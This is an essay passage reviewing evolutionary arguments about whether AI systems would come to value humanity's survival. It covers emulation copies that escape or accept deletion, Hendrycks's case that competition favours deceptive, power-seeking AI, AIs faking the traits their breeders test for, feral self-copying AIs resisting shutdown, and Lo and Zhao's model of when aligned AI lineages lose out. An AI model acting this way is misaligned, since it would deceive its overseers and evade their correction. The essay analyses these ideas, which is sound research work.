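Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that selection could strongly favour such loyalty. He considers software models of human brains that can do people's jobs. An owner could save a model when it was most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task and then delete the copy. Shulman thinks this might multiply the model's output several times over. A copy that cared mainly about itself would prefer to escape, while one that cared about the aims it shared with the other copies would accept deletion. If competition had driven wages down to the price of computer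 time, even a modest advantage would let the copies that accepted deletion outbid the rest. In the abstract of a talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applies the argument to copied software minds in general and compares them to social insects.

Copies like these would be hard to deter. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90% of its members to retaliation. People who feared for their lives would have a strong reason not to strike. A group of copies that cared only about their shared aims could replace the lost 90% by running more copies on new hardware. Earlier we considered protecting people by making sure that an AI would lose a lot if it attacked them. This would work much less well if the AI didn't consider the deletion of most of its copies much of a loss.

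The same loyalty could help people if the original AI cared about them, because its copies would start with the same concern. Shulman suggests shaping the character of early brain emulations to be benevolent, and notes that restoring a saved version can stop values from drifting. But V would then be positive because of what the original valued, and kinship among the copies would only help preserve those values.

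### Weights and genes

A present-day AI is unlikely to have acquired kin altruism the way the robots did. Its weights, like the robots' 33 genes, determine how a neural network behaves and can be copied. But developers mostly train an AI by repeatedly adjusting the weights of one network, for example by rewarding answers that people judge to be true, whereas the robots' genomes changed only between generations, as some robots passed on more copies than others. If a network in training gives something up, usually no relative benefits and passes on the same tendency. Developers could create something closer to the robots' situation by training copies in teams and rewarding each copy for the team's success.

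The robots' networks turned six sensor readings into wheel speeds and a decision to share. They had no concept of a relative or of another robot's welfare, so the robots also didn't reason about whom to help. A more capable AI could work out that a copy shared its weights, but that wouldn't necessarily make it care about the copy. It could also have a reason to make its copies loyal to one another without any selection. Shulman gives the example of an emulation, A, that cares equally about two future copies, B and C. A will probably get more of what it wants if B and C care equally about each other, so it has a reason to make them that way.

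Engineers can also use Hamilton's rule without any inheritance. *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (2026) adapts it for teams of robots that differ in value and face different risks. A robot accepts a loss if the benefit to its team-mates, weighted by their "relatedness", is large enough. Relatedness can reflect shared objectives or a team-mate's importance. Designers could in principle make an AI treat people as having high relatedness to it. The AI would then have a reason to help people who shared none of its model weights, but only because its designers had chosen to give it one.

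## Human beings, their kin and their species

Unlike the simulated robots, many people want humanity to survive. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people in the United States and China whether it would be good or bad if humans went extinct within a hundred years. Between 66% and 70% of each sample said it would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. These majorities are well short of the near-unanimity that Haggstrom assumed.

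Hamilton's rule helps explain why people look after their children and siblings. But almost everyone who would die if humanity went extinct is a stranger, and the rule doesn't explain why people would make sacrifices for strangers. The wish to save the species must therefore have come about in some other way.

### Sharing almost all our DNA

Any two people have the same DNA at about 99.9% of positions. In "Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection" (1979), Richard Dawkins argues that it is a mistake to infer from such similarity that a gene for helping anybody at all would spread because whoever received the help would almost certainly carry the same genes. He asks what would happen if animals that helped everyone lived alongside animals that helped only close relatives.

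Suppose, using invented numbers, that nearly every animal in a population is a universal helper, which gives up 1 offspring so that a random member of its species can have 3 more. A few mutants give the same help, but only to a full sibling. Universal helpers spread their help evenly, so every animal, including the mutants, gains an average of 3 offspring from them. Both types give up 1 offspring to help, which leaves each with a net gain of 2. But a mutant's sibling has a 50% chance of being a mutant too and helping it, which adds another 1.5 on average, so the mutants become more common.

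Now suppose nearly every animal helps only its sibling, so that each is 2 ahead. A rare universal helper gives up 1 and has a sibling that helps it only half the time, so on average it is 0.5 ahead. Universal helpers do worse in both populations. Relatedness leaves out the DNA that all the animals share because both kinds of helper have it, so it makes no difference to the result.

### The good of the species

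According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the mid-twentieth century many ecologists and some students of animal behaviour, such as Konrad Lorenz, routinely assumed that natural selection would produce whatever was good for the group or species. They often didn't notice that selection among individuals doesn't guarantee this.

Suppose the members of a species breed less when food is short, which saves the species from starving. An animal that breeds as usual will leave more young than its neighbours, and the young will inherit its habit. After enough generations every animal will breed as usual, even if the species starves as a result.

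In *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, George Williams concluded that a species is important for classifying living things but isn't itself adapted to anything. He found no mechanisms in animals or plants whose function is to keep their species going. Dawkins argues in *Foxes in the Show* that an adaptation must be good for some entity, normally the gene, that selection favoured because of that benefit.

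Williams accepted that selection between groups could in principle produce altruism, but he claimed that selection within groups nearly always overwhelms it. ProSocial World's *Truth and reconciliation for group selection*, which takes the other side, notes that he meant groups of animals that needn't be closely related, so his claim left room for altruism within families. Mathematical models seemed to support him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they appeared to show that group selection would have a significant effect only in a narrow range of conditions.

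### Groups within a species

Supporters of multilevel selection, the view that selection acts on groups as well as individuals, reply that altruists can become a smaller share of every group and still become a larger share of the whole population. Suppose there are two groups of 100. Without altruism, everyone would have 10 offspring, and offspring take after their parent. Each altruist has 1 fewer offspring but adds 5 to its group's total, shared equally among all the members.

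| | Altruists at the start | Offspring per altruist | Offspring per non-altruist | Altruists in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 13 | 14 | 78.8% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 10 | 11 | 18.5% |
| Both together | 50% | 12.4 | 11.6 | 51.7% |

Altruists do worse than their neighbours in both groups, but most of them live in the group that has more offspring. If each group had started with 50 altruists, their share would have fallen to 47.9%. Altruists gain overall because they are clustered, as with siblings. An altruist lives in a group that is on average 68% altruists, and a non-altruist in one that is 32% altruists. The difference, 0.36, acts as the relatedness in Hamilton's rule. Multiplied by the benefit of 5, it gives 1.8, which is more than the cost of 1. Altruists keep gaining only if they keep ending up together. If the two groups never mixed or re-formed, non-altruists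 would eventually take over both.

The evolutionary biologist David Barash objects to arithmetic of this kind. Quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *David Barash disses group selection as an explanation for altruism* (2015), he complains that one such model starts from the assumption that groups with altruists do better. He says he could prove in the same way that he can outrun Usain Bolt, by assuming that he runs 100 metres in 8.9 seconds. He allows, though, that humans might be a species in which group selection is possible. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma, in an assessment of Williams's book after fifty years quoted by The Evolution and Medicine Review, takes its lesson to be that lasting adaptations attributed to group selection can always be better explained by the advantage to individual members.

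Culture may have made group selection stronger in humans. When people move between groups and have children, the groups become genetically more alike. But newcomers often adopt local customs, so groups can stay culturally different for centuries. Groups can also punish members who break the rules, which reduces the advantage of being selfish. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and others argue that customs of sharing and fighting together spread because the groups that had them grew, conquered their neighbours or were imitated. This is a plausible account of why people cooperate with thousands of strangers, which is hard to explain by genes alone.

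But none of this would produce concern for the whole species. ProSocial World's *Why is everyone still so muddled about selfish genes* warns against confusing the good of the group with the good of the species. A group might be a band of hunter-gatherers or a nation, while a species usually contains many groups. In the table, altruism spreads because Group 1 outgrows Group 2. A custom that helped both groups equally would not spread through competition between them, but a group that killed its neighbours and took their land might gain a great deal. So even if group selection is as powerful as its supporters claim, it would mainly have made people loyal to their own group.

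The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection* describes a tradition from Darwin to Sober and Wilson which holds that group selection can explain why people sometimes have truly altruistic motives. Dawkins and Williams, by contrast, thought group selection rarely happened and saw human altruism as a struggle against nature. On either view, wanting all of humanity to survive goes beyond anything that selection directly favoured.

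### Wanting children without wanting genes

People could go beyond spreading their genes because selection never made them care about doing so. It gave them hunger, lust, love of children, friendship and sympathy, which in ancestral conditions usually led to more surviving relatives. People want the objects of these motives for their own sake, and those objects are proxies for fitness because they used to go along with it.

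In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares proposes tests of whether people care about inclusive fitness itself. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanical system better at finding safe places with plenty of food. If you worry that this would put off potential partners, they will also make you just attractive enough to compensate. An agent that wanted only to spread its genes would accept, but Soares wouldn't, and he expects that most people wouldn't either.

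He also asks whether parents would feel that almost everything of value had been lost if their children moved from living cells to silicon. He then imagines someone offering to kill you now and use your atoms to build a machine that spreads your particular genes as widely as possible. A fitness maximiser would consider this close to the best offer it could receive.

Yudkowsky and Soares add evidence in *A lot of people want kids*, another of their companion pages. Sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors, though a man who wanted to spread his genes would pay the bank. Most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children, and birth rates are now falling. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, making the child immune to every illness without changing the child's personality. They expect many parents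 would be thrilled, and nearly everyone would accept it once it was cheap and reliable.

Some readers disagreed in the comments under Soares's post. Shoshannah Tekofsky said she knew people who made all their major decisions with the number and quality of their offspring in mind. She thinks humans are mediocre fitness maximisers whose surroundings have changed too fast. In her view, sex was a good proxy for having children until birth control became available, and selection should now favour people who want children, regardless of how much they want sex.

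Ben Pace replied that a woman could now have 50 or 100 children, or in exceptional cases tens of thousands, if other women carried her eggs, and that a society of fitness maximisers would have rushed to do this. Tekofsky answered that such a woman would face a severe backlash, and her children might too. Rob Bensinger pointed out that people in richer countries tend to have fewer children. If so, a real fitness maximiser should be strongly tempted to raise many poor children with few options, and the idea shouldn't disgust them. Tekofsky has shown that some people want descendants very much, but the disgust is hard to explain if their goal is to spread their genes.

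Motives aimed at proxies can also extend to people whose survival does nothing for one's genes. Someone who feels sympathy when a child cries may feel it for a neighbour's child, or for one on the news or in a novel. People adopt children and send money to strangers abroad. This concern is a by-product of selection, but it is still real, and the people who feel it need not be secretly trying to spread their genes. A later section considers whether learning where a value came from should make us doubt it.

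### What the human example suggests about AI

Yudkowsky and Soares use the gap between human values and fitness as a warning about AI. Natural selection favoured fitness for millions of years, yet it produced humans, who invented birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI trained to be kind may similarly end up caring about kindness only in the way that people care about fitness. It would then use new technology to get what it actually wanted, and the result might only faintly resemble what people call kindness.

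In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell considers the same history a success. He measures success by the number of copies of human genes, which he puts at more than ten thousand times the figure for a typical great ape species. He says that if intelligent creatures tended to lose interest in reproducing, we should expect to find the ruins of earlier extinct civilisations, perhaps built by intelligent dinosaurs. He doesn't think it matters that people aren't consciously trying to spread their genes, because a mixture of other motives has spread them very well.

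Several commenters reply that Cannell has chosen the wrong measure, because selection increases a gene's share of the population, whatever happens to the total. The gene for breeding through a famine would increase its share even while it was destroying the species. Cannell answers that selection also acts on larger units such as species, and that the choice of measure doesn't matter unless it makes humans a failure. Another reader proposes total body mass as the measure and says that only cattle would then do better than people, and only because people breed them for food.

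Cannell is right that motives aimed at proxies can serve an outcome for a long time without anyone valuing that outcome. An AI might likewise keep people alive because it wanted something that happened to require them. But a large population is no evidence that anyone cares about its members, as the example of cattle shows. The arrangement also lasts only as long as pursuing the proxy still produces the outcome, and human technology is already separating sex from reproduction.

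Quintin Pope objects to using evolution as a guide to AI at all. In a comment under Soares's post, he argues that evolution shaped human values only indirectly, through the brain's learning processes and reward systems, and that people then formed their values during their lives. Our ancestors also had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection had no chance to favour brains that learned to value it. He compares shaping values this way to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by controlling only the shape of its body at take-off. AI training, by contrast, changes the network that makes the decisions, and that network will presumably have a concept of human values while training continues.

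James Payor replies that the training method is nearly as blind as evolution, because it makes whatever small change improves the result, and the network has no separate part labelled "values" for it to adjust. He also thinks our ancestors did have ideas close to fitness, such as the power of their family or the number of their descendants. Pope answers that people do tend to value those ideas more than inclusive fitness, as his account predicts.

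Pope's account explains well why people love their children and don't care about their genomes. It weakens the argument that an AI must miss its developers' target because humans missed evolution's. But an AI could have a good concept of human survival and still give it no value, so we can't infer V from Pope's argument.

Robin Hanson, an economist who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, thinks the human mixture of motives may not last. In *On Evolved Values*, he predicts that with enough further evolution our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants. People now rely on many separate habits and desires that they poorly understand. He argues that in varied and changing conditions, a creature with one abstract goal could more easily work out which actions would serve that goal. He applies this to both biological and artificial descendants. He sees no way to prevent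 this outcome except to stop evolution, which would take a strong government over all of civilisation, and he thinks that would not be worth it.

Hanson gives the example of someone who builds a useful bridge but has fewer descendants than their rivals as a result. There will then be fewer people like the builder in future. The same would be true of people who gave up having children to work on preventing human extinction, unless others copied them fast enough. One reader objects that culture has varied far more than genes, and has changed much too quickly for evolution to explain. This is a good reason to doubt Hanson's prediction for the near future. But if he is right in the long run, people would come to value their own descendants' success relative to their rivals', and would lose, among other things, their concern for the species.

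### Most people and everyone

Surveys can show whether people value the species itself or only the people in it. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three hypothetical outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than that between the first and second, because only the third would end humanity's future, but he expected most people to disagree.

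In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% dying and extinction. If only deaths matter, the first difference is four times as great, since it covers 80% of people and the second covers the remaining 20%. Choosing the second difference meant finding extinction "uniquely bad".

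The team gave different descriptions to different groups. For one group, the victims were zebras. For another, people became sterile and nobody died. The team asked a third group to remember the long-term consequences, and told a fourth that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

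| Description | British sample (1,251 people) | US sample (855) | Oxford students (196) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes alone | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| A very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

All the increases were statistically significant except the one for sterility in the United States. So without prompting, most people saw human extinction mainly as a very large number of deaths. The answers about zebras fit this, because participants seem to have seen the loss of the zebra species as bad in itself, but thought first of the victims when asked about humans.

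Some participants may have taken the reminder that humanity would have no future if everyone died as a hint about the answer. The description of a wonderful future also changes what there is to lose, so it does more than remind people. Still, the size of the change suggests that many people hadn't thought about the future and found that they cared about it when they did. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, though this doesn't show that reflection caused their answers. In a small group whose main cause was preventing such disasters, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting.

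People's concern for the species also has limits. When Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight aims for society, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of better transport and fewer car crashes. In this report's terms, most people have a positive V, but it isn't large enough to outweigh everything else.

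### Projects that need a future

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that people depend on humanity's survival more than they realise. By "afterlife" he means other people's lives after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal old age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In a second case, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but no more babies are born.

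Scheffler expects that many projects would then seem pointless. A scientist would have little reason to begin research on a cancer treatment that might take fifty years. Political reformers would have no later generations to benefit from their reforms, and even writing history or composing music might lose much of its appeal. If he is right, people's confidence that their projects are worthwhile depends partly on expecting others to live after them. So even a person who pursues only their own goals and has no particular feeling for humanity would have a reason to want humanity to survive.

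The second case is especially useful because nobody loses any years of life, so any distress people would feel about it can't be fear for themselves or their friends. Coleman and colleagues provide modest support for Scheffler. On average, their participants thought even a painless extinction would be bad, and the loss of all human progress was among the reasons they endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad.

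Scheffler is guessing how people would feel in a situation that nobody has faced. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt replies in the same book that many activities would keep their value, such as enjoying music and relieving one another's pain. Hardly anyone gives up a project because the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, so the argument applies mainly to an end that comes soon. Even with these limits, the argument seems true of much of what people do.

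Whether Scheffler's argument applies to an AI depends on what role people play in the AI's project. Suppose an AI wants to cure human diseases so that people can live well. Its work would lose its point if everyone died, just as a cancer researcher's would. But this AI already values people's lives, so it would learn from Scheffler's argument only something that followed from its own goal.

A human author has to hope for human readers, but an AI that wants its histories read might be able to build readers that were more numerous and more attentive. Likewise, medieval masons needed later generations to finish a cathedral, while an AI with a thousand-year project could finish it itself or leave it to its copies. These AIs would value people only for services that something else could provide.

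A paperclip maximiser would care about humanity's end only if it affected the number of paperclips. If it expected to shut down next year, it would want something else to keep making them, and in that sense it would have a reason like the one Scheffler describes. Any agent with a long-term project has reason to want a future that contains whatever the project needs. Human projects usually need people because they began among people, as contributions to a family, a science or a country. An AI's project may have no such connection to people.

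### What thinking can add

People loved their children and defended their villages long before anyone worried about the end of the species. Coleman and colleagues note that the secular idea of human extinction is recent. Thinkers began to assess the possibility only in the Enlightenment, when new work on geology, population and probability helped show that humanity could end. People also had to be persuaded by argument that humanity's future mattered. Concern for the species therefore comes partly from culture and reflection, though it draws on much older feelings.

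Learning to reason better doesn't always increase this concern. Coleman and colleagues gave some participants a 10-to-15-minute lesson in calculating expected value, but those participants placed no higher priority on preventing extinction than the others did. A short lesson is a weak test, but the result is what we should expect if reasoning can only build on what a person already cares about.

This also explains why a few sentences about a happy future changed so many answers in Schubert's study. The participants already cared whether people were happy, and they learned from the description how much happiness extinction would prevent. A paperclip maximiser would understand the same sentences at least as well. It would update its forecast of how many people might live and how they would feel, but it would still choose the plan that produced the most paperclips.

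## AI lineages shaped by natural selection

In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler asked what would become of people if machines evolved. In an article called "Darwin among the Machines", he predicted that machines would one day rule the world, and that people would be to them what the horse and the dog are to us. He still thought the machines would probably treat us kindly, because they would depend on us as much as we depend on the lower animals.

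An AI might work out that it needs people, but natural selection could also favor helpful AIs that never consider this. If people copy helpful AIs more often than unhelpful ones, helpful AIs will become more common, whatever they believe or intend. However, an AI's dependence on people doesn't by itself ensure that it will treat them well, just as people depend on hens without treating them kindly.

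### Selection for selfish systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection would instead turn AIs against us. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more survival and reproduction than others. None of these requires DNA. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) disputes Hendrycks's conclusion but agrees that AI systems meet the conditions. Models such as GPT, Claude and DeepSeek differ from one another. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 form a line of descent. Companies with successful models get ahead of the others.

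Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and governments towards agents that are "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI only not to get caught. The rival's AI would have more options, so it would sometimes make more money, and other companies would copy it. Hendrycks calls AIs with these traits selfish because of how they behave, and doesn't claim that they would mean any harm. He doubts that kinship or returned favours, which can lead animals to help one another, would protect people from AIs that were better than us at everything.

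Berglas, in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, goes further and argues that selection would leave AIs with no goal except to go on existing. He imagines several superintelligent AIs that all make paperclips. One loses that goal by accident and puts all its resources into its own survival. It gradually displaces the others, which still spend resources on paperclips. The same reasoning would apply to an AI with a positive V, since keeping people alive would put it at a disadvantage to rivals that didn't.

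This argument holds only if AIs have rivals of similar strength and errors keep changing the goals of their copies. A paperclip maximiser that foresaw the competition could put off making paperclips until it had won, and check its copies for changes to their goal. If it ended up with no rivals, there would be nothing left to select among. Selection for reproduction can also produce creatures that want many other things, as it did with humans. Berglas describes a pressure on AI goals that could be strong in some conditions, but he hasn't shown that it would always prevail.

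### Who controls the breeding

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that Hendrycks shifts from one meaning of natural selection to another. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what decides which individuals reproduce. Dogs meet all three conditions, but breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and a dog that attacks people usually dies or doesn't breed. Many breeds have become gentle and obedient as a result. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, meaning that no intelligent agent chooses which individuals reproduce.

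Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and feral if they have escaped that control. House cats are somewhere in between, because most of them choose their own mates. By this test, AIs are domesticated, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models in the wild. When a chatbot encourages suicide or tells a journalist to leave their spouse, Boudry says, its maker quickly tries to eliminate the behaviour. Domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, because an army could select them for how well they kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

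Hendrycks could answer that competition prevents developers from selecting for safety, because a company that does so will lose to one that doesn't. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries, since customers and regulators demanded it. These examples support their case less well than they suggest, because an aircraft crash is obvious and easy to trace to an airline, while an AI that misleads outsiders undetected may please its owner for years. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI would be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and even its makers don't understand how it works. They compare those makers to plant breeders before modern genetics, who sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident.

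Unlike a dog, an AI might also discover what its breeders are looking for and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so this can't explain where the selfishness came from. For selection to produce it, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers noticing and reacting. Their reply is fair if the deception has to be deliberate, but a breeder who sees only test results will favour whatever passes the test, which could include AIs that don't intend to deceive anyone.

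Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that feral AIs could well come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Such AIs would copy themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and compete for computers and money over many generations. Even then, very intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to natural selection. That wouldn't necessarily help us, since they would presumably design successors to serve the goals they already had.

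### Whether AI already evolves

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) draws a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. The paper defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve, and says it "may soon emerge" from current trends. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) puts this more strongly, reporting that, according to the paper, we are entering the era of evolvable AI.

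The team worries about how fast AI could evolve, according to a press release from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN. Animals mostly have to wait for random mutations to produce something useful, but an AI could pass what it had learned directly to its successors and improve itself by design. The team wants human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be centralised and complete. According to *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, a post by the blogger prior probability, Boudry published a reply in July that describes evolvable AI in its title as "not yet a Darwinian threat".

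Part of this disagreement is about what counts as evolution. AI systems already evolve if Lewontin's three conditions are enough, but mostly don't if evolution also requires them to reproduce without human supervision. Under either definition, people currently have a lot of influence over which AIs spread, and it matters whether that influence is enough to favour AIs that help us.

### Copies, shocks and restarts

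Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, built a mathematical model to find out when Butler would be right. In the model, AIs belong to lineages, groups of copies that share a training recipe or model weights and pass on their behaviour to their successors. Each cycle of training and use lasts from a few months to a year. In each cycle, every copy is either aligned or self-directed. An aligned copy gives up part of its resources to do something useful for people, such as public-health work, while a self-directed copy uses all its resources to make more copies. "Aligned" describes only what a copy does, whatever its goals are. Each lineage has an inherited aligned share, f, the fraction of its copies that serve people.

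In a normal cycle, each self-directed copy leaves m copies for the next cycle, and each aligned copy leaves m(1 − c), where c is the fraction it loses by serving people. Most cycles are normal, but with probability p a shock hits the whole lineage at once, perhaps because of a fault in the weights that all its copies share. Copies then survive only if someone restores them. People prefer to restore aligned copies, much as a city short of electricity might first restart the AIs that run its hospitals. They restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. A lineage may also be able to repair itself. The variable a is what each copy gains from these repairs, as a fraction of what it would gain if people restored it.

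If we count being restored by people as 1, the average number of copies that each copy leaves is as follows.

| | Shock | Normal cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned copy | s + a | m(1 − c) |
| Self-directed copy | 1 − s + a | m |

Lo and Zhao compare lineages by their expected logarithmic growth. Let t = 2s − 1, which is the difference between an aligned copy's chance of being restored and a self-directed copy's chance. A lineage's growth rate is then

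p log(1 − s + a + tf) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − cf)).

The calculation uses logarithms because a lineage's size is multiplied by a new factor in every cycle, and one factor of zero ends the lineage however well it did before. Suppose shocks have a 2% chance in each cycle, serving people reduces growth by 10%, people target perfectly, and lineages can't repair themselves. Over 100 cycles, we would expect two shocks. The table shows each lineage's size as a multiple of the size a wholly self-directed lineage would reach in 98 normal cycles.

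| Aligned share | After 98 normal cycles | After two shocks as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.61 | 0.0015 |
| 20% | 0.14 | 0.0055 |
| 100% | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |

The self-directed lineage does best until the first shock, which destroys it because people restore none of its copies. If m is 1.5, the self-directed lineage has more offspring on average, at 1.47 per copy per cycle against about 1.44 for the lineage with a 20% share. But the lineage with a 20% share ends up the largest. It gives up a little growth in every normal cycle by serving people, and in return a fifth of its copies survive each shock.

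### Help that benefits every lineage

This insurance works only because people are more likely to restore the copies that helped them. If they restored copies at random, s would be one half, and selection would not favour alignment.

Suppose one lineage spends a tenth of its resources helping people, who then build power stations that let every AI lineage grow 50% faster. The helpful lineage grows 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 times as much as it would have if no one had helped, while its self-directed rival grows 1.5 times as much. Both are better off, but the helpful lineage still loses a tenth of its size relative to its rival in each cycle, exactly as it would have without the power stations.

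Every AI might therefore depend on people, and do badly if people died out, while selection still favoured the AIs that left it to others to help people. Dependence would make machines kind only if the kind ones got some benefit that the others didn't, and Butler's guess leaves out this condition.

### Rewards and Hamilton's rule

People can also favour helpful AIs in normal cycles by giving them extra chips, data or money. Suppose a reward adds a fraction B to what a self-directed copy normally produces. An aligned copy gets the reward with probability s and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s, so an aligned copy gains tB more on average. Lo and Zhao prove that selection favours full alignment, with every copy serving people, whenever targeting is better than random and

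tB ≥ c.

They point out that this resembles Hamilton's rule, with t in place of relatedness. Both measure how strongly a benefit goes to the individuals that bear its cost. If people reward 90% of aligned copies and 10% of self-directed ones, t is 0.8. A reward of 0.125 then just offsets a cost of 0.1, since 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1. An AI could thus evolve to help people who share none of its weights, if they reward it accurately and generously enough.

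### Restoration without rewards

If people only restore AIs after shocks and never reward them otherwise, the share that selection favours is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/t − (1 − p)a/t,

held between 0 and 1. The formula comes from finding the value of f at which the growth rate stops rising. The term p/c is the value of the insurance, which is greater when shocks are common and serving people costs little. The next term takes off what self-directed copies get when people restore them by mistake. The last term takes off what the lineage can do for itself.

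With p at 0.02 and c at 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Accuracy (s) | Self-repair (a) | Aligned share (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Even in the best case, only one copy in five helps people. When people get one decision in ten wrong, that share falls to about 0.08, and it reaches zero once a passes about 0.063. A lineage therefore has no evolutionary reason to help people once it can do about a sixteenth as much for itself as they can do for it. Better targeting could offset some self-repair, but even perfect targeting can't sustain helping once a reaches about 0.20. If accuracy is below about 0.855, helping isn't sustained even when the lineage can't repair itself at all.

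Selection can also raise a. Suppose a lineage can spend some of its resources on its own backup systems. With s at 0.9 and c at 0.1, each unit of resources it spends on serving people brings eight units of restoration, because t/c = 0.8/0.1. Selection then favours spending only on service if a unit spent on backups brings seven units of restoration, and only on backups if it brings nine. Alignment here disappears abruptly, as soon as backups bring more restoration per unit than serving people does.

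Alignment can also end without any new technology if people can restore only so many copies. When the number of AIs doubles, the human help available to each one halves, so a doubles. If a starts at 0.01 and s is 0.9, alignment ends when the AI population is a little over six times its original size. A large shock can bring alignment back by reducing the number of AIs. But if the AI population can keep growing without human restoration, alignment eventually ends for good because there are too many AIs for a shock to bring it back.

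### Enough help for people to survive

Some alignment may still be too little. Lo and Zhao add a simple equation for the human population, in which its growth rate is

g + w(fu − (1 − f)d).

Here g is how fast the population would grow without AI, u is the good that aligned activity does, and d is the harm that self-directed activity does. The weight w rises as AIs become more numerous relative to people. If w can rise without limit, g eventually hardly matters, and the human population keeps growing only if fu is greater than (1 − f)d, which is to say when

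f > d/(u + d).

If aligned activity does twice as much good as self-directed activity does harm, at least a third of copies must serve people to offset the harm. In the example above, restoration could produce a share of at most 0.20. Selection would then preserve some help for people, but the human population would still shrink towards zero if AIs could also outgrow humanity without being restored by it.

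People do better if AIs can't repair themselves at all. As the human population falls, there are fewer people to restore AIs, so each shock destroys more AIs. The remaining AIs do less harm, and people recover. Lo and Zhao ran a simulation with an aligned share of 0.20, below the 0.32 that people needed. The human population fell until the AIs collapsed, and then grew again. Lo and Zhao prove that AIs in this position can't drive the human population steadily to zero. This is the closest the model comes to supporting Butler, but the AIs don't become any kinder. Their dependence on people protects people through repeated disasters.

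If AIs can repair themselves and outgrow people, luck may decide whether humanity survives. A larger human population can do more to restore AIs, which raises the aligned share, and a higher share helps the population grow. A falling population has the opposite effect. In two simulations with the same starting point, people survived in the one that had five shocks in the first human generation and died out in the one that had a single shock. The extra shocks held back the AIs long enough for people to become numerous first. In 52% of 1,000 such runs, the aligned share reached the level that people needed within ten human generations.

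### When people stop checking

The arrangement depends on people finding out which AIs have helped. This takes time and money, while everyone may benefit from the better-behaved AIs that result. Lo and Zhao suppose that some people accurately target helpful AIs for restoration and others restore AIs at random. If both groups benefit equally, those who restore at random do better because they avoid the effort and expense, and targeting dies out.

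If careful people never make mistakes, p is 0.02, c is 0.1 and there is no self-repair, about 71% of people must be careful before selection favours any alignment. Below that share, being careful benefits no one. Above it, carefulness can spread only if enough people are careful to begin with and they get some extra benefit that others don't.

In the model, people inherit their carefulness and reproduce at different rates. In reality, companies and governments would probably do most of the checking and could fund it through prices or taxes. The result is therefore better read as a reason to organise the checking than as a prediction that nobody will do it.

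A very reliable AI might also leave few people able to restrain it. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider people who can still manage without AI. This independence puts them at a disadvantage except when AI systems fail, so selection favours less of it as failures become rarer.

### Penalties and appearances

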